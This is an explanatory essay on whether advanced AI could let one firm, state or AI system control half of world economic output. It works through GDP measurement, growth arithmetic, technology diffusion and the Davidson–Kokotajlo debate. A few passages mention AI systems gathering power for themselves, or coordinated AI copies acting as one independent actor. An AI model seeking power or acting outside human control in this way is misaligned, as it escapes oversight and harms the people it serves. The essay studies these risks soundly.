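# Could advanced AI let one actor control half of world economic output?

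## What it would mean to control half of world output

World output is the value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists measure it by adding up the gross domestic product (GDP) of every country. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts a total of about $128 trillion for 2026. The United States produces $32.64 trillion of that, or 25.5%, and China $21.55 trillion, or 16.8%, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). No company produces as much as 1% of world output.

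Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could upset this spread. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do. To get more workers today, a country has to wait for people to grow up or move in, but whoever has AGI could get more labour by building more chips and running more copies of the software. If one actor had much better AI than the rest, or far more hardware to run it on, its output might grow until it exceeded everyone else's combined. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), but calls the conclusions tentative. Rose Hadshar treats it as one danger among several in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for people choosing careers based on the problems they could help solve.

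### Whose output it is

"Controlling half of world output" could mean several different things, and an actor might manage one without the others.

GDP measures production within a territory, regardless of who owns the producers. The World Bank's definition, given in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), is the sum of the value added by all resident producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Value added is a producer's sales minus what it buys from other producers. A car plant in Bavaria therefore adds to Germany's GDP even if its owner is American. Federico (2015), in *How does multinational production affect the measurement of competitiveness?*, describes a growing disconnect between figures based on geography and those based on ownership. American multinationals had about a fifth of their employees abroad at the start of the 1980s and about a third by 2017, according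 to Brookings' *Global Goliaths*.

A firm's contribution to world GDP is its value added across all countries. Its owners receive less than that, because the firm pays wages out of value added before it makes a profit. According to figures cited by 80,000 Hours, about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour. So a person who owned every company on Earth today would receive at most about half of world output, and would still owe tax on it. If AI replaced the workers, the owner's share of output would rise even if ownership of the companies stayed the same.

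An actor can also direct output that it neither hosts nor owns. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use German factories to build robots. The robots would add to Germany's GDP, and if several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gain. The AI developer would direct the technical side of production but might have no say over who gets the robots. That falls short of control, which requires being able to withhold the output or send it elsewhere over local objections.

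An actor controls half of world output in a given year if the operations it can direct, even against objections, have a combined value added of more than half of world GDP. For states, most writers instead use the GDP of the territory, which is far easier to measure but overstates what any government can direct.

### Comparing a company with a country

Popular comparisons of companies with countries mostly use the wrong number for the company. Fortune (2026) compared the stock-market values of American companies with national GDPs and found that Amazon was worth more than Brazil's annual output, and the chip designer Nvidia more than Japan's. Fortune notes that the two quantities measure different things. A company's market value is what investors will pay now for all the profits they expect it to make in the future, while GDP is one year's production. Amazon is the largest American company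 by value added, but Canback, in *Comparing Country and Company Size*, calculates that it would rank 63rd among countries in 2025, a little below Ethiopia and Venezuela and a little above Finland.

Revenue also misleads because it includes the work of a company's suppliers. Tellusant's *The Largest U.S. Companies in 2023* gives an extreme hypothetical case in which one firm sells a pen for a trillion and one dollars, and the buyer immediately sells it back for a trillion. The first firm now has the largest revenue in the world but a value added of one dollar. Among real companies, Tellusant puts value added at 3% of revenue for Cardinal Health, a distributor, and 87% for Morgan Stanley, a bank.

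80,000 Hours makes this mistake in its profile when it argues that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. It divides Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by a world GDP of $110 trillion and gets 0.6%. The conclusion still holds, because a company's value added cannot exceed its revenue, and Walmart has the largest revenue of any company.

Walmart's real share is much lower. *Comparing Companies to Nations* (2017), a blog post, put its revenue at $485.9 billion, its operating income at $22.8 billion and its operating expenses at over $100 billion. Income and expenses total roughly $125 billion, a quarter of revenue, which overstates value added because some of the expenses are payments to other firms. *Factoid watch* (Quiggin, 2003) reported about the same fraction for big companies like General Motors. A quarter of Walmart's $680 billion revenue is about $170 billion, or 0.14% of world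 output. A starting share between 0.1% and 1% is therefore realistic for the very largest firms.

The same confusion lay behind the popular claim Quiggin was answering, that 51 of the world's 100 biggest economies were corporations. De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big are the Big Multinational Companies?*, had redone the count with value added and found multinationals "surprisingly small" compared with many states. Only 37 corporations were in the top 100, and only Walmart and Exxon were in the top 50.

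A country's share of world output depends on how its output is converted into a common currency. The figures of 25.5% and 16.8% use market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity instead applies one set of prices everywhere, so that a haircut in China counts the same as a haircut in America, as DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* explains. The order then reverses, with the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) giving China 19.6% of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.6%. No country is close to half by either measure. Purchasing power parity is the better guide to how much a country produces, but market rates better show how many chips and machine tools it could buy from abroad, which matters more for a race in AI.

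### What makes an actor single

The actor could be a firm, a state or an AI system, and each would have to meet a different condition to count as a single actor.

A firm is the closest to being a single actor. It has one board and one set of executives, who can order a division to stop selling to a rival. Forethought thinks a company would probably be better coordinated than a country, and so more likely to refuse trades that help others catch up. But a firm is subject to a government's laws, so it would meet the test for controlling its output only if that government could not overrule it or chose not to.

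A state such as the United States has the opposite problem. It starts with a large share of world output but controls it loosely, because the output comes from firms that compete with one another and sell abroad whatever is profitable. To keep its technology at home, the American government would have to block many sales that raise American GDP. It already restricts exports of AI chips, but Forethought argues that going much further would take a large effort and offend values that many Americans hold, though a small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI might do it.

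Whether anyone controls half of world output depends heavily on what counts as a single actor. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world GDP, by Forethought's count. They are not a single actor, because the French and Japanese governments do not take orders from the American one. If they were, they would have passed the threshold long ago.

An AI system could run as a large number of copies, perhaps in several companies' data centres. These copies would count as one actor only if they pursued the same ends and coordinated on them, and if the system made its own decisions. As long as a developer can switch the system off or give it other work, its output counts as the developer's. A factory in Texas could otherwise be counted three times, under the AI that runs it, the firm that owns it and the state that governs it. To avoid this, it is sensible to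 credit the output to whichever of them would prevail in a disagreement. 80,000 Hours limits its profile to small groups of humans, but acknowledges that AI systems might also gather power for themselves and that the two cases can't be cleanly separated.

### Why half, and what half does not give

An actor with more than half of world output produces more than everyone else combined. Below that point, a coalition of the others can always be bigger. Forethought uses this to show why the United States could not simply "go it alone" at its present size: the other 75% of the world economy could trade among themselves and form the larger unit. But suppose a leader has 60% of world output, and a complete break in trade would cut output everywhere to a third. Everyone knows the leader would still have 60% after the break, so it can bargain for better terms without carrying out the threat. This example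 assumes that the break hurts all sides in proportion. A leader that bought its chipmaking machines abroad might lose a larger share of its output than the others and fall below half of the world total.

Controlling more than half of world output would be a very large step, but it comes before what 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world", which means ending up with something like 99% of resources. 80,000 Hours lists having more than half of GDP as a starting condition for that. The actor would also have to accept lower output for a while, keep its technology from spreading, and not worry that a faction within it might later outgrow the rest of it in the same way.

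Economic weight is different from power, though. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An actor with half of world output would partly meet the first condition but might never meet the other two. It could be a democracy with millions of shareholders and nuclear-armed rivals, or a firm whose offices the police can enter. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead, so its argument concerns only economic dominance.

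Taking power also doesn't require much output. According to a list that 80,000 Hours takes from research on coups, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Its profile gives AI-assisted seizures of power and interference with what people know the same prominence as economic routes. Someone who controlled an automated army could take power without first controlling the economy.

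### The arithmetic of shares

How fast would an actor have to grow? Call its share of world output s. The rest of the world then has 1 − s, and the ratio s/(1 − s) is the actor's size relative to everyone else. If the actor grows faster than the rest, the natural logarithm of this ratio rises each year by exactly the difference between the two growth rates, the growth gap:

ln(s/(1 − s)) after t years = ln(s/(1 − s)) today + growth gap × t

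When an actor controls half of world output, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is 1, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is zero. An actor that starts with 25% has a ratio of 1 to 3, whose logarithm is −1.10. To raise that to zero in ten years, the actor's output must grow 11 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's.

| Starting share | Who is near it today | Gap needed for half in 10 years | Gap needed for half in 20 years | Actor's yearly growth in the 10-year case, if the rest grows 3% |
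|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | United States | 11 points | 5.5 points | 15% |
| 17% | China | 16 points | 8 points | 21% |
| 1% | larger than any firm | 46 points | 23 points | 63% |
| 0.1% | a very large firm | 69 points | 35 points | 105% |

The gaps are continuously compounded rates, so a gap of 46 points on top of 3% growth comes to 63% growth over a full year. A firm that starts at 0.1% of world output has to roughly double relative to the rest of the world every year for ten years.

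The IMF forecasts world growth of about 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The research institute RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If one actor got all of that gain and the rest of the world got none, a country with a quarter of world output would need 29 years to reach half, and a firm with 0.1% would need about 180. By comparison, multinationals grew at roughly the same pace as the whole economy up to 2017, according to Brookings.

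This arithmetic works the same way above 50% as below it. If an actor's output grows 11 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, its share will rise from 25% to 50% in ten years and, if the gap persists, to 75% in the next ten and 90% in the ten after that. Output here means the value of what is sold, at the prices it sells for. A developer whose AI did a thousand times as much work next year, at a thousandth of the price, would gain no share.

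### Exponential and superexponential growth

Exponential growth means growing by a steady percentage, so an economy always takes the same time to double. Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes. Forethought notes that countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both keep that pace, it will stay eight times the size.

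Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate in this formula is always k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. If one economy starts at size 2 and grows at 4% a year, and another starts at size 1 and grows at 2%, then after 20 years the larger has reached 10 and grows at 20%, while the smaller has reached 1.7 and grows at about 3%. The larger economy is now six times the size of the smaller instead of twice, and the gap between their growth rates has widened from 2 percentage points to nearly 17. Five years later, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so no real economy could follow it to that point.

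Whether growth can take this form depends partly on returns to scale. Returns are constant if doubling all inputs, such as machines, buildings and workers, doubles output, and increasing if it more than doubles output. An economy that could manufacture all its inputs and reinvested a fixed share of its output would grow exponentially under constant returns and superexponentially under increasing returns. Until now, no economy could manufacture workers. AGI, together with robots for physical work, would remove that limit. Forethought's case for accelerating growth rests mainly on this change, though Forethought acknowledges that most economists expect no large acceleration.

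If growth sped up equally everywhere, every country would keep its share of world output. The leader's share grows only if its growth rate depends on its own size, or on technology that others lack.

### Has anyone put a probability on it?

None of the sources discussed here gives a numerical probability that one actor will reach half of world output. Forethought finds it "quite plausible" that the United States could rise above half because of its lead in AI. It thinks the leading AI country could probably go on to outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, but leaves open whether any country would make that effort. It considers such growth plausible but unlikely for a single company. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes to concentrated power "quite speculative". Stead and Hobbs offer a framework but no forecast. A reader commenting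 on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the LessWrong forum makes the boldest claim, that even a small nation could easily do it with a head start of years, or maybe only months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

The closest thing to a numerical estimate comes from a survey, cited by 80,000 Hours, of researchers who had published in top AI journals. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. But that estimate concerns the speed of technological progress, and explosive progress that reached every country at once would not change each country's share of world output.

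## Why the largest economy might grow fastest once AI can do most work

Writing for Forethought in August 2025, Tom Davidson argued that even if every country got AGI on the same day, their shares of world output could still shift, because the largest economy would grow faster than the others and keep extending its lead.

Once AI and robots can do the work, an economy can spend its output on building more of them, which raises output and pays for still more. Some of them do research, which makes the rest more productive. If each round of this loop adds a larger percentage to output than the last, growth accelerates. A larger economy is further along this path, so it grows faster than a smaller one at any given moment. If the process ran to its end, the leader would have more than 99% of world output.

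For a leading economy to reach half of world output, output would have to double every couple of years. Forethought thinks this is plausible because AI labour and physical infrastructure might eventually double in weeks. The simplest version of the argument also assumes that countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

### When a larger economy grows faster

The loop accelerates only if there are increasing returns to the inputs that an economy can build up by reinvesting its output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory behind this. At present, labour is the bottleneck. An office that doubles its computers but keeps the same staff does not get twice as much done. Lasting growth has therefore needed technology that makes each worker more productive, and in rich countries this technology has improved by about 2% a year since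 the Industrial Revolution.

If machines could replace workers completely, output would be Y = AK, where K is the number of machines and A is the number of new machines each one can build in a year. Suppose each machine can build half a machine a year, the economy reinvests 30% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 15% minus 5%, or 10% a year. The growth rate is the same whether the economy has a thousand machines or a billion, because twice as many machines build twice as many new ones. These constant returns give only steady exponential growth, so two economies of size 60 and 40 would both grow 10% a year and keep their shares of total output.

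Steady growth could still be very fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy with fixed technology and constant returns that invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing hardware able to match one human worker would cost about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a guess at how much computation the brain performs. At that cost, an economy that saved at least 20% of its output would grow more than 30% a year, which is their threshold for "explosive" growth. But the model gives large countries no advantage over small ones.

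Growth accelerates if A rises. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next. But if A rose at the same pace everywhere, growth in all countries would accelerate together. A larger economy grows faster than the others only if its size gives it a higher A. Research could have this effect, because a larger economy can run more AI researchers.

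Both papers derive essentially the same condition for this, in different notation. It can be written as:

Output = A × K^α

Growth rate of A is proportional to K^λ / A^φ

Growth accelerates if α + λ/φ > 1

The exponent α describes how output responds to more machines when technology stays the same. It equals 1 if a second identical factory makes as much as the first. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when more resources go into it, and φ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Both papers take λ/φ from a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who estimated it at about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, permanently doubling research effort supports a level of technology about 25% higher. If α is also 1, doubling both machines and research multiplies output by about 2.5, so returns are increasing.

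Erdil and Besiroglu point out that α could fall as low as 0.68 before growth stopped accelerating. Land and minerals would push α below 1, because an economy cannot manufacture them, but probably not as low as 0.68. Trammell and Korinek estimate that under 5% of income goes to natural resources, which suggests an α of about 0.95. An irreplaceable resource might still stop growth eventually, though they doubt this will happen in the foreseeable future.

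The condition is much harder to meet if AI automates research but production still needs people, because λ/φ alone would then have to exceed 1. Bloom's economy-wide estimate is far below that, but the figure for semiconductors is about 5, and Trammell and Korinek infer a value above 1 for the efficiency of AI software. So automating research alone could conceivably make growth accelerate, but automating production too makes this far more likely. Increasing returns could also come from data. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economy gathers data, which never wears out, and uses it to automate more tasks. Together with investment in capital, this also produces runaway growth.

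Some historical evidence supports the theory. Before modern times, more output meant more food, which meant more people and more ideas. Trammell and Korinek note that the economist Michael Kremer used a model of this kind, with people in place of machines, to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. The loop broke around 1900, when rising incomes stopped producing larger populations, and AI could restore it. Erdil and Besiroglu find this fairly persuasive, but acknowledge that the reliability of the ancient data is disputed and that institutions may matter more for growth than the number of workers.

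However, increasing returns don't by themselves show that the largest economy would grow fastest, because any number of people can use an idea at once. If a discovery in the largest economy quickly raises A everywhere, the increasing returns apply to the world as a whole, and the largest economy gets no special benefit from its size. Its size helps it grow faster than others only if its discoveries stay at home for a while. Forethought considers copying by followers the most serious objection to its argument.

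### How a 60–40 lead widens

To compare two economies under Forethought's formula, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), it helps to turn the formula upside down:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

The reciprocal of output falls by the same amount each year in both economies, so the difference between their reciprocals stays constant. If their outputs start at 60 and 40, and they don't trade or copy from each other, that difference is 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. When the leader's output reaches 600, the follower's reciprocal is 1/600 + 1/120 = 1/100, so its output is 100. When the leader reaches 6,000, the follower is at about 118.

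The constant k sets the speed. The table uses k = 0.0005, so that the leader starts out growing at 3% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% | 5% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% | 5.9% |

For the first twenty years this looks like an ordinary difference in growth rates. Most of the change comes in the last few years. The follower never shrinks, and its growth keeps accelerating. It is on exactly the same path as the leader, 16 years and 8 months behind. Its share collapses because the leader grows so much during that lag.

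The formula reaches infinite output four months after the last row. No real economy could do that, although *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a strong acceleration possible. The leader's final share depends on what stops the acceleration. If no economy could grow faster than 10% a year, the leader would reach that speed first, and its share would settle at 84% once the follower reached it too. With a limit of 30% a year, the leader's share would settle above 99%. But if output itself had a limit, the leader would stop there and the follower would catch up. This is one reason Forethought also considers whether a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space.

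### Trade, chips and the danger of setting a precedent

Countries trade, so a country's growth doesn't depend only on its own size. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, each uses the other's inputs to grow, and the size that matters is their combined size. Forethought concludes that larger trading blocs, rather than larger countries, would grow faster. By the formula above, if the United States stopped trading, starting from its present 25% of world output, and other countries kept trading with each other, its share would fall below 5% by the time their combined output had grown tenfold.

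An actor therefore needs about half of world output before the argument works in its favour, so size alone cannot get anyone to half. The main thing Forethought thinks could do so is a lead in AI. It notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times the US share of 25% would be 200%, so the eightfold rise must be in the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of the total.) Britain's rise shows that such a shift has happened before, but Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output, and one case is little evidence of how likely another is.

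A bloc such as the United States and its allies could start with more than half of world output without any such shift. Forethought thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for these countries to extend today's export controls on AI chips until they leave authoritarian countries behind, though the lead would then belong to a group of countries rather than a single actor.

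Even an actor with more than half of world output might still need the rest of the world. The formula treats output as one quantity, but an economy needs many specific goods, and no country makes them all. Chips are the clearest case, because making them involves steps in many countries. Forethought gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of those machines.

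Forethought replies that the loss would be temporary. A leader might accept a large drop in output for the sake of lasting dominance, threaten a break to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually enough that its output never fell. A sudden break makes sense only late in the acceleration, when the economy is already growing fast enough to recover quickly. If output doubles every year, a country recovers from a threefold drop in 19 months. At 5% growth it would need more than 22 years, and a rival bloc that kept trading would overtake it long before then.

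Isolation could also slow a country's growth permanently, for instance if its domestic chips stayed worse than the ones it used to import. In the 60–40 example, if isolation cut the leader's k by a third and left the follower's unchanged, the two economies would always grow at the same rate and the leader's share would stay at 60%. With any larger cut, the follower would eventually overtake the leader. Gradual withdrawal, which Forethought finds especially plausible, would avoid much of this problem because the leader could build its own suppliers before giving up the foreign ones. But it would also give other countries time to notice and do the same.

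The last of these objections is that a majority bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a precedent for its own members to do the same to each other. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. After seven rounds, only two people are left in the bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc formed in the first place.

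Forethought doubts that this would deter everyone. People stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. Members of a bloc might also use AI to bind themselves never to split, or share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller group could use to exclude the rest. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. Forethought finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing. The objection is therefore stronger against alliances than against states, although a government that could not control its largest companies would face the same problem at home.

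### Will growth accelerate at all?

The argument fails if AI never speeds up growth very much, and most economists expect that it won't. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with exceptional records of accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents were paid and spent eight hours on the survey on average. They forecast American economic growth, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming that progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

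The rapid scenario is close to what Forethought envisions. In that scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
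|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 5.3% |

None of these rates would bring the United States to half of world output soon. If it grew 3.5% a year and the rest of the world grew 3%, it would take more than 200 years to go from a quarter to half. But the economists were uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave growth a 10% chance of exceeding 7% in the late 2040s. At 7%, the United States would need about 29 years if the rest of the world stayed at 3%.

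Economists disagreed widely about growth even when they assumed the same AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues found that this disagreement explained more of the spread in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Economists who expected modest growth most often cited delay, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

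The researchers contacted 4,866 experts. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited, although reweighting the answers for experience and location changed the results little. The survey closed in February 2026, so the 14% doesn't reflect AI progress since then.

These forecasts conflict with the theory less than they seem to, because the rapid scenario has AI surpassing humans at most tasks, and the theory requires something closer to all. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which output requires many different tasks and a shortfall in one reduces total output, so the tasks that only people can do limit growth. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows exponentially, at a constant rate. Growth accelerates once no tasks require people, or once automation outpaces the supply of machines.

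People who study growth models closely also disagree about how much AI will speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030. In the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. Trammell and Korinek found no sign in economic data up to 2025 that growth is about to accelerate. They call this weak evidence against an acceleration, because one that started with automated research would give little warning.

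Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI changes the economy, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. As an example of a bottleneck, they note that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

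*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues the opposite. It estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, and says that once the two are comparable in size, a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. But it also expects slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development. Both sides therefore expect clinical trials to slow progress, but they disagree about how much of the economy is limited in the same way.

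If much technological progress depends on experiments that can't be sped up, the largest economy loses the advantage of its size, even in a world that grows quickly. A country with twice as many AI researchers cannot finish a five-year trial in half the time. Trammell and Korinek consider a similar case, in which some experiments must follow others, so technology can improve only so fast however many researchers there are. Large and small economies near that limit would improve their technology at almost the same rate. Differences in growth would then come from how quickly each country could test and adopt new technology, and a smaller country with faster regulators might grow faster than a larger one.

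## Whether a technological lead widens or fades

A technological leader has to discover new techniques, which is slow and expensive, while everyone behind it can copy them. Economists call this spread of techniques technology diffusion. It happens through trade, publications, leaks, espionage and reverse engineering, and national leads have usually ended this way. An actor with less than half of world output gets no advantage from size alone, so a lead in AI would have to raise its share above half before the others caught up.

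### How earlier leads ended

Britain's eightfold rise during the Industrial Revolution did not last. Its economy is now an eighth the size of America's, by Forethought's figure, and makes up about 3% of world output. Britain could fall behind without getting poorer, as long as other countries grew faster. A RAND blog post, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, attributes the end of Britain's monopoly on machinery, and later of America's dominance in semiconductors, to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns.

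After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting techniques that already existed. By 2022, according to a chart in Forethought's essay, inflation-adjusted output per person was about $52,000 in the United States and about $47,000 in both Japan and South Korea. China's was about $19,000, a little over a third of the American level. India's was still only about $7,000, so having existing techniques to copy does not guarantee that a country catches up.

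A country can also catch up with the leader in income per person without taking away much of the leader's share of world output. Japan and South Korea now produce about 90% as much per person as the United States, but they have far fewer people, and the United States still produces a quarter of the world's output. Rich countries can lose share quickly without any technological collapse. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, at purchasing power parity, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. The paper attributes the fall to fast growth in emerging markets and slow growth in Germany and many other member states.

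### How long a lead has to last

These reversals took decades, but the leaders were growing too slowly to pull far ahead in that time. If followers copy everything a leader does after a fixed delay, the leader's advantage equals its growth during that delay. With a ten-year delay, the leader's output is 26% higher than the followers' if output doubles every 30 years, and about a thousand times as high if output doubles every year.

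The table shows how long before everyone else a leader would have to start growing fast to reach half of world output. The calculation assumes that everyone else's output stays constant during this delay and then grows at the leader's pace.

| Leader's output doubles every | Delay needed, starting from 25% of world output | Delay needed, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 years | 100 years |
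| year | 19 months | 10 years |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| month | 7 weeks | 10 months |

Diffusion can therefore be quick by historical standards and still come too late. Whether it does depends on how long the delay is compared with the time the leader's output takes to double. People who expect AGI to transform the economy disagree about both the delay and the doubling time.

### Why AGI might spread anyway

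Tom Davidson, who made the case for a runaway leader in Forethought's essay, also gives the main reasons to expect the technology to spread. A country that led in AGI would have abundant cognitive labour, but to get the most value from it, the country would need to combine it with physical labour, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American AI companies would compete fiercely to sell cognitive labour to the people who own those resources.

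Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. Factories around the world would build the first advanced robots. Those robots would build the next generation in the same places, so production would stay spread out. The American government could ban AI companies from selling abroad, but they would lose much of their revenue, and their customers might switch to Chinese competitors.

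Rivals would also gain knowledge in other ways. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computation to answer a question. Davidson thinks that even that graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A customer who buys access to a model can train another model on its answers, and a rival who obtains a chip or a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

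The argument is stronger about where production happens than about who profits from it. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could keep most of the gains from foreign factories, gradually buy the factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy American technology. A robot plant in Germany adds to German GDP whoever owns it, so this kind of diffusion is a bigger obstacle to the United States reaching a 50% share than to a company that owns plants everywhere.

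### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at the speed of the people doing them. Suppose AI lets the leading country make progress at 100 times the normal pace, and foreign engineers need six months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. By the time they succeed, the leader has made as much further progress as would once have taken 50 years, and the copy is obsolete.

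Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks. Once AI systems do all the research, no human employee has to know the important secrets, so a spy has nobody to recruit. Stopping AI systems from leaking should be easier than stopping a whole industry of people. A more advanced AI would also be better at keeping out hackers.

Davidson accepted that spying would decline but thought that selling products and publishing results had always spread more knowledge than spies did. He also saw no reason for copying to stay slow, because someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had and can use AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up imitation at least as much.

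Kokotajlo answered that this assumes both sides have similar AI, whereas he was imagining a leader whose AI was months ahead. How much advantage such a lead gives depends on whether there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress by improving AI software, without needing more chips. Davidson estimated that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He conceded that German companies using Chinese AI might then be too slow to copy American products.

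But a software explosion would eventually run out of improvements, and others would then get AI about as good as the leader's. By then, the leader would need to have used its temporary lead to gain a majority of the world's useful factories and machines. Davidson thought that with a six-month lead, physical capital would have to double in less than three months, and he was unsure whether it could. By the arithmetic in the table, a leader starting with a quarter of world output and a six-month lead would need to double its output about every four months. Kokotajlo expects the industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion and to be fast enough.

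They also disagreed about whether followers could rent the leader's AI. If two American developers were about equally advanced, German companies could buy access to the best AI in the world and use it to copy American products. A sole developer would have good reason to refuse to sell access. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for a single AI project with no close competitor, and a country with several competing developers would probably need its government to restrict their sales. A lead in time may also not be enough without hardware. Kokotajlo considered a case in which Israel was six months ahead with 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, but dropped it because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would catch up quickly.

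Kokotajlo is right that a fixed delay matters more as growth accelerates, which follows from arithmetic. His case is weaker where it assumes that factories would speed up as much as research. If building and testing things still took years, foreign engineers would have years to copy them.

### Is there a second Great Divergence?

Historians call the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause another one. It finds that the United States leads in most measures of AI, with China second and the European Union third, but the size of the lead varies a great deal:

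| Measure | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity for AI, May 2025 | about 74% of the world total | about 26% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | China: $9 billion |
| Best AI models, late 2025 | first | Israel, in seventh place, 11 months behind |
| Visits to ChatGPT, November 2025 | 19% | 81% |

The figure for computing capacity comes from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's large AI chip clusters. Private investment understates China's effort, because its public sector spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. Half of all generative AI use in 2024 was in middle-income countries, but less than 1% was in low-income countries.

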